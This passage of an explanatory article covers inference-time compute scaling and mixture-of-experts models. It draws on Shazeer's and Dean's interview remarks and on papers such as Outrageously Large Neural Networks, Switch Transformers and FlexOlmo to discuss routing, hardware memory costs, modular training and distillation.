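A program can also run the model several times. If a model solves a problem in 10 percent of attempts, ten independent attempts will include a correct one 65 percent of the time, and fifty will do so 99.5 percent of the time. The program then has to pick out the correct attempt, which it can do with tests for software and proof checkers for mathematics. Without such a check, it can choose the most common answer, but that fails when the model usually makes the same mistake.

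Search combines the two approaches. Dean told Patel that a system might explore a few ways of solving a problem, drop one that isn't working and put more effort into another. It might also look things up.

These methods use different amounts of computing resources even when they produce the same number of tokens. A model that reasons for ten times as long fetches about ten times as many keys and values, ten times as often, so this part of the memory traffic grows a hundredfold. Ten separate attempts of the original length increase it only tenfold, and the chip can run them as a batch. Long reasoning is often worth the extra resources because later steps can build on earlier ones, which separate attempts cannot do.

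### How much better the answers get

After Shazeer forecast an "explosion" from models that think harder, Patel asked whether developers already knew how to use 100 or 1,000 times the compute and get correspondingly better results. Shazeer replied that researchers were "working out the algorithms as we speak". Dean was more cautious, saying that Google's experiments showed better answers with ten times the compute, but that he wanted a bigger improvement than they were getting.

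Published results support both men. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) made a 32-billion-parameter model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 50 to 57 percent, a gain of two problems out of 30, and then levelled off. Models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning can improve much more. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examined OpenAI's curve for its o1 model, in which a hundredfold increase in inference-time compute raised the AIME score from about 20 to about 80 percent.

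That is an average of 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase, so the gains look roughly logarithmic, as Shazeer suspected they were in training. Ord objects that a developer can spread the cost of a better-trained model over billions of answers, but extra reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. A hundredfold increase in reasoning would eliminate the model's cost advantage over the paperback in Shazeer's comparison, but far less of its advantage over an expert, so his argument is much stronger for difficult professional work than for conversation.

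More reasoning also cannot fix every kind of error. A model that has misread a picture may reason at length from the wrong facts. Better training may fix such errors more efficiently.

### IQ points and the demand for 2030

Shazeer described the trade-off to Patel as a choice between a personal assistant for $10 a day and a smarter one for $20 a day. He guessed that each doubling of spending on compute might make the assistant 5 or 10 IQ points smarter.

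Under this guess, spending ten times as much adds 17 to 33 points, and spending a hundred times as much adds 33 to 66. IQ compares people with other people, so the numbers mean little for a model whose strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's. The pattern of rising cost per point is still useful. Going from $10 to $20 a day costs $1 to $2 per extra point, while going from $640 to $1,280 costs $64 to $128.

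How much compute people would buy depends on how much each point is worth to them. If each is worth a fixed $5 a day, another doubling brings $25 to $50 a day of benefit, and the owner should stop once a doubling costs more than that. Shazeer expects the benefit to grow much faster, because he imagines the assistant turning a "10x engineer" into one worth 100 or even 10 million ordinary engineers. The benefit from each doubling could then cover the cost of the next. His forecast depends more on this assumption than on the exact number of points each doubling adds, and he offered no evidence for it.

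He guessed that the compute used to help each person would be "astronomical", and mentioned the power output of the sun. At 10⁻¹⁸ dollars per operation, the $10-a-day assistant would use about an eighth of an H100 running constantly at full speed. Giving even that much to eight billion people would take over 900 million H100s, more than 400 times the supply in his 2023 calculation, and cost $29 trillion a year, about a quarter of the present world economy. It would be easily affordable only if the economy grew a hundredfold, as he predicted. Dean, who only partly agreed with the forecast, said that getting even part of the way there would take a lot of compute.

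Dean's own estimate for 2030 had three parts. Better answers could take 50, 100 or 1,000 times as much compute per request. More users and heavier use could multiply demand by 10 to 100, since he thought only 10 or 20 percent of computer users had discovered chatbots. Larger models could multiply it by another 10 to 100. Multiplying the lowest figures gives a 5,000-fold increase, and multiplying the highest gives a ten-million-fold increase.

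Chip production is not growing fast enough for that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, it would grow roughly 100-fold in five years. Even if the capacity to run models grew fourfold every year, it would increase only 1,000-fold in five years, about a fifth of Dean's lowest total. Unless more efficient models make up the rest, some of the demand will go unmet.

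SemiAnalysis found that H100s available to rent without a long contract had sold out in early 2026, and that the price of a one-year contract had risen almost 40 percent in five months, from $1.70 an hour. Shazeer was right that people would want far more inference, but their demand has made an old chip more expensive. His argument for using more compute per answer depends on compute staying cheap.

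## Sparse and modular models

A mixture of experts is a sparse model, meaning it uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, while a dense model uses them all. In his 2025 slides, Shazeer describes his 2016 work on the design with the phrases "More Parameters", "Not more computation" and "Runs at MatMul Speed" (MatMul is short for matrix multiplication).

Researchers had already proposed switching parts of a network on and off, but the hard part was making this fast, because chips are much slower at branching than at arithmetic. Shazeer's design switches whole blocks, each large enough to keep a chip busy with matrix multiplication.

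### How the router chooses experts

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, put a layer of up to 131,072 experts between two LSTM layers. Each expert was a small network with about a million parameters. A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, *x*, and the layer processes it in four steps:

1. The router multiplies *x* by a grid of learned parameters, which gives one score per expert, and adds some random noise to each score.
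2. It keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to minus infinity.
3. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are weights that add up to one, and every rejected expert gets a weight of zero.
4. The chosen experts process *x*, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

With *G*ᵢ(*x*) for the weight of expert *i* and *E*ᵢ(*x*) for its output, the layer's output is

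*y* = *G*₁(*x*)*E*₁(*x*) + *G*₂(*x*)*E*₂(*x*) + … + *G*ₙ(*x*)*E*ₙ(*x*).

Nearly all the terms are zero, and the computer skips them. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and *k* is 2. The first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the computer doesn't run the other two. Training adjusts the router along with the experts. If a larger weight for the first expert would have reduced the error, training raises that expert's score for similar tokens.

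Without a correction, the router keeps choosing the same few experts, because the experts it chooses get more training, improve faster and then receive even more tokens. Shazeer and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the error. They summed each expert's weights over a batch, divided the standard deviation of these sums by their mean, squared the result and multiplied it by a constant. If four experts have sums of 40, 30, 20 and 10, the mean is 25, the standard deviation is 11.2 and the squared ratio is 0.2, whereas equal sums would give a ratio of zero.

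Experts whose weights have equal sums can still do unequal amounts of work, since one may get a few tokens with large weights and another many tokens with small ones. A second penalty evens out the number of tokens each expert receives. Compared with using neither penalty, using both reduced the busiest expert's load from 17.8 to 1.14 times the average and the model's perplexity from 39.8 to 35.6.

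### What the extra parameters bought

The main experiment used 100 billion words of news. All the models did roughly the same amount of arithmetic per word. The parameter counts leave out the input and output layers.

| Experts | Parameters | Perplexity after 10 billion words | After 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 million | 54.5 | 47.0 |
| 256 | 273 million | 42.8 | 35.3 |
| 4,096 | 4.3 billion | 38.9 | 30.9 |
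| 65,536 | 68.8 billion | 38.2 | 28.9 |
| 131,072 | 137.6 billion | 39.8 | 29.2 |

The gains from adding experts were large but shrank as the model grew, and the last doubling of the number of experts made the model worse, possibly because each expert then saw too little text. More text helped the larger models most. "MatMul speed" was also somewhat overstated. Each chip did 0.72 trillion operations a second with 65,536 experts, against 1.23 trillion for the model with no experts.

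On a smaller collection of news, a sparse model slightly beat the best published result for the same number of passes over the text, with 6 percent as much computation. Giving a sparse model of similar size 16 times as much computation lowered perplexity from 34.1 to 28.0. Extra parameters therefore supplemented computation rather than replacing it.

In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) applied the idea to the transformer and simplified it. Shazeer and his coauthors had assumed in 2017 that a router must compare at least two experts to learn anything. The new router sent each token to only one expert, which worked well and reduced the traffic between chips. They also merged the two balancing penalties into one. Their largest model had 1.6 trillion parameters and reached a given error four times faster than T5-XXL, a dense model with 11 billion parameters, on the same hardware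 budget. But a second sparse model, which had 395 billion parameters and did about seven times as much arithmetic per text as the largest, ended with a lower error.

### Why the whole model must stay in fast memory

Shazeer told Patel that a chip serving a sparse model can't ignore the experts a token doesn't use, because an efficient server handles many requests at once and their tokens go to different experts.

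DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model from 2024, has layers with 256 experts, 8 of which process each token. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, each expert processes an average of 4,096 × 8 / 256 = 128 tokens. The chips still read every expert from memory, but they do less arithmetic because each expert processes only about a thirty-second of the batch.

Smaller batches use fewer experts, but the hardware reads each expert's weights for fewer tokens. If the router chose at random, a batch of 32 tokens would still need about 64 percent of the experts, and each of those would process only one or two tokens. A single token needs only eight experts, so somebody running the model alone avoids most of the reading but loses the benefit of batching. Shazeer called running it this way "massively inefficient".

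Ma and Patterson's memory figures imply that an H100 must use each one-byte parameter on about 120 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy. A dense model needs a batch of about 120 conversations to do that, while the sparse layer needs nearly 4,000.

A mixture-of-experts model also needs enough memory to hold all its experts. Shazeer says the minimum is enough high-bandwidth memory for the whole model. A trillion parameters at one byte each need 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes apiece, before the server stores any keys and values. The chips must then send tokens to one another, because a token's experts may be on different chips. In the 2026 Sequoia interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the firm's founder says that Nvidia's fast links connect 72 chips, while Google's connect about 8,000, though data often has to pass through other chips on the way.

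Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Shazeer and Dean that only companies of a certain size could serve very large sparse models. Dean replied that a model doesn't have to fill a data centre. He said popular experts could have several copies, while a rarely used one, such as an expert on Tahitian dance, could be kept in slower memory. A small company can also rent the chips, but only large AI companies and hosting services that pool many customers' requests to the same open model have thousands of simultaneous users. Without that many users, a sparse model still reduces the amount of arithmetic, but arithmetic is cheap compared with the memory the model takes up.

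### Dean's modular proposal and Shazeer's response

In today's mixtures of experts, all the experts in a layer are usually the same size, and developers train them together. Dean told Patel he wanted something more "organic", in which some experts use 100 or 1,000 times as much computation as others. Some tokens might pass through many layers and others through one. He thought a very hard request should get 10,000 times as much computation as a very easy one, perhaps even a million times.

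Dean also wanted different teams to train different parts of the model. At present, adding text in more languages to Gemini's training can mean leaving out computer code, so the model gets better at those languages but worse at coding. Under Dean's plan, a small group could prepare good data for Southeast Asian languages, train a module on it and attach the module to the main model. A hundred teams could work this way at once. Google built Pathways, the software that trains Gemini, partly to run such irregular models and update their pieces at different times, but Dean said the Gemini team wasn't yet using some of those abilities.

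Shazeer liked the idea of "glueing" models together, but raised an objection from his own work. Researchers learn what to build by comparing complete training runs, and the comparison is cleanest when both runs start from scratch. If a model has grown piece by piece for years, it is hard to tell whether an improvement came from a new method or from the older pieces. Dean answered that researchers could freeze the rest of the model and compare two versions of a single module. Shazeer agreed that this might make research cheaper and faster, since retraining one module costs much less than retraining the whole model.

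Dean also suggested modules with restricted access, such as one trained on a company's internal documents. Shazeer went further and wanted "the piece of the model that's just trained for me", with all his private data in it. His account of batching implies that a private module would be inefficient to run. It would process only its owner's tokens, so the server couldn't spread the work of reading its weights across thousands of users. The module would have to be small, or its owner would have to pay for an underused chip.

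Dean later seemed to prefer another method for personal data. In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, he said Google would probably not train Gemini on his email and would rather let one shared model search it when needed. He still wanted modules for health, robotics and 200 more languages, where a model needs to learn far more than it can look up during a conversation. He also expected general models to beat specialised ones in most cases.

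### A test with separately trained experts

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, tried part of this plan at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They wanted organisations to contribute to a model without handing over their data. They began with a dense public model of 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner (simulated, in this case) then received a copy and did the following:

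- The owner built a small mixture of two experts, both copied from the public model.
- The owner froze one expert and the attention layers, and trained the other on 50 billion tokens of its own data.
- The owner also trained that expert's row of the router, which started as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents.

The researchers trained each new expert alongside the same frozen one, so they could put them all into one model without training them together. Removing a data set later only requires deleting its expert and its row of the router.

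They compared the methods on 24 tasks, using four experts for public text, mathematics, educational text and code.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Best earlier way of merging models | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Experts trained together, same compute but half the data | 46.3 |
| Experts trained together, same data but twice the compute | 51.5 |

Separate training therefore did not lower the score at equal compute, but training together on all the data still gave the best model. When the researchers trained without the shared frozen expert, the score fell sharply, to 38.8.

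The full version has eight experts and 37 billion parameters. It averaged 52.4 on a wider set of tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. That is a relative gain of 24 percent, less than the 41 percent in the paper's abstract. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since the full version uses 20 billion parameters for each token, nearly three times as many as the public model. On programming it scored 17.2, below the 21.0 that the code model scored alone.

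Deleting the news expert hurt news writing and had little effect on other tasks, which is what Dean's restricted modules would need. It is less certain that such modules would keep their training data private. When the researchers gave the model the first 32 tokens of documents from the mathematics data, they got it to reproduce what followed for 0.7 percent of the documents, compared with 0.1 percent for a model that wasn't trained on that data. They advise owners of sensitive data to use a training method with formal privacy guarantees, and private email would surely count as sensitive.

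FlexOlmo tests only one part of Dean's proposal, training modules separately. Its experts are all the same size, each token uses four of them however hard the problem is, and nobody kept improving the modules over several generations. It is also far smaller than the models Dean had in mind.

### Making a large model small

Both men saw distillation as the way to make such a sprawling model practical. A small student model is trained on both the token that came next and the probabilities that a larger teacher model gives to the alternatives. If the teacher gives "mat" 40 percent and "sofa" 10 percent, the student learns about both words from a single example.

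Dean told Latent Space that the method grew out of work on about 50 specialist image models at Google, each trained to be good at a different subject, such as mammals or indoor rooms. Together they worked well but cost too much to serve, so he and his colleagues compressed them into one. He described to Patel a model that would do this continually. Each module would have a large version and a small one learning from it. Once the small version had caught up, the system would delete the large one, add new capacity and start again. The model could use the small version for an easy mathematics problem and the large version for a hard one.

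Shazeer complained about current distillation, saying "I just want it to work faster", and asked for a technique that could instantly distil a giant model onto a phone. Much of the compute goes to running the teacher model. Training a student with 5 billion parameters takes about 30 billion operations per token, and running a teacher that uses 100 billion parameters adds another 200 billion.

Distillation can also lose much of the teacher model's ability. Fedus and colleagues distilled a sparse teacher with 3.8 billion parameters into a dense student with 223 million, which kept about 30 percent of the teacher's advantage over a dense model of the student's size. Google appears to do much better now. Dean says that for several generations, its small Flash model has matched or beaten the previous generation's larger Pro model, though better data and training methods presumably helped too.

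### Whether people can understand the experts

Patel doubted that anyone could build understandable modules, because researchers had often struggled in public work to determine what each expert does. Shazeer replied that he had found experts "relatively easy to understand". He said you could just look at the experts in the first paper, and he remembered one that received words for cylindrical objects.

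The 2017 paper prints examples for three of the 2,048 experts in a translation model, and none of them handles cylinders. One expert received words about research and innovation. Another received "a" in phrases such as "plays a critical" and "assume a leadership", and a third received words like "rapidly", "swift" and "quick". These patterns are clear, but Shazeer and colleagues chose which experts to print and listed only the words with the highest weights, so each expert could also handle many unrelated words further down its list. Even among the printed examples, the third list includes "static" in one of its phrases and part of the word "recurrent".

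Shi and colleagues found that their router usually sent each subject, such as mathematics, to the expert trained on it. This is weaker support for Shazeer than it seems, because his claim was about experts that develop their own specialities when trained together, and these experts were each trained on one subject from the start. The router also often used the public expert and chose different combinations at different layers, so even with labelled experts, it isn't simple to explain how the model reached an answer.

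Neither Shazeer nor Dean thought the system needed people to understand its experts. The router learns where to send each token whether or not anyone knows what each expert does. Understanding matters more if a company promises that deleting a module removes a particular skill or data set. With FlexOlmo, a company can make that promise about data without interpreting the experts, because of how the data's owners trained them.

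### What had become standard by 2026

Sparsity is now normal in large models. Dean told Dwarkesh Patel that Gemini 1.5 Pro was a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion, or 5.5 percent, for each token. OpenAI and Anthropic say little about the design of their main models, but Dylan Patel told Sequoia that both companies' models are sparse and that OpenAI's are much sparser. This is an analyst's judgement, and he gave no parameter counts.

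The modular part of the proposal has not caught on in the same way, and hardware may be one reason. According to Dylan Patel, DeepSeek sized the experts in V3 to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and those in V4 to suit Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and a Huawei chip. He says this is why DeepSeek's models run badly on Google's chips. Developers who gain so much from fitting every expert to a chip have little incentive to let experts grow to different sizes. Dean told Patel he would need to see evidence of the benefits before Google changed how it develops Gemini. When he spoke to Latent Space, he still described modules that fit together as something it would "be nice" to have.
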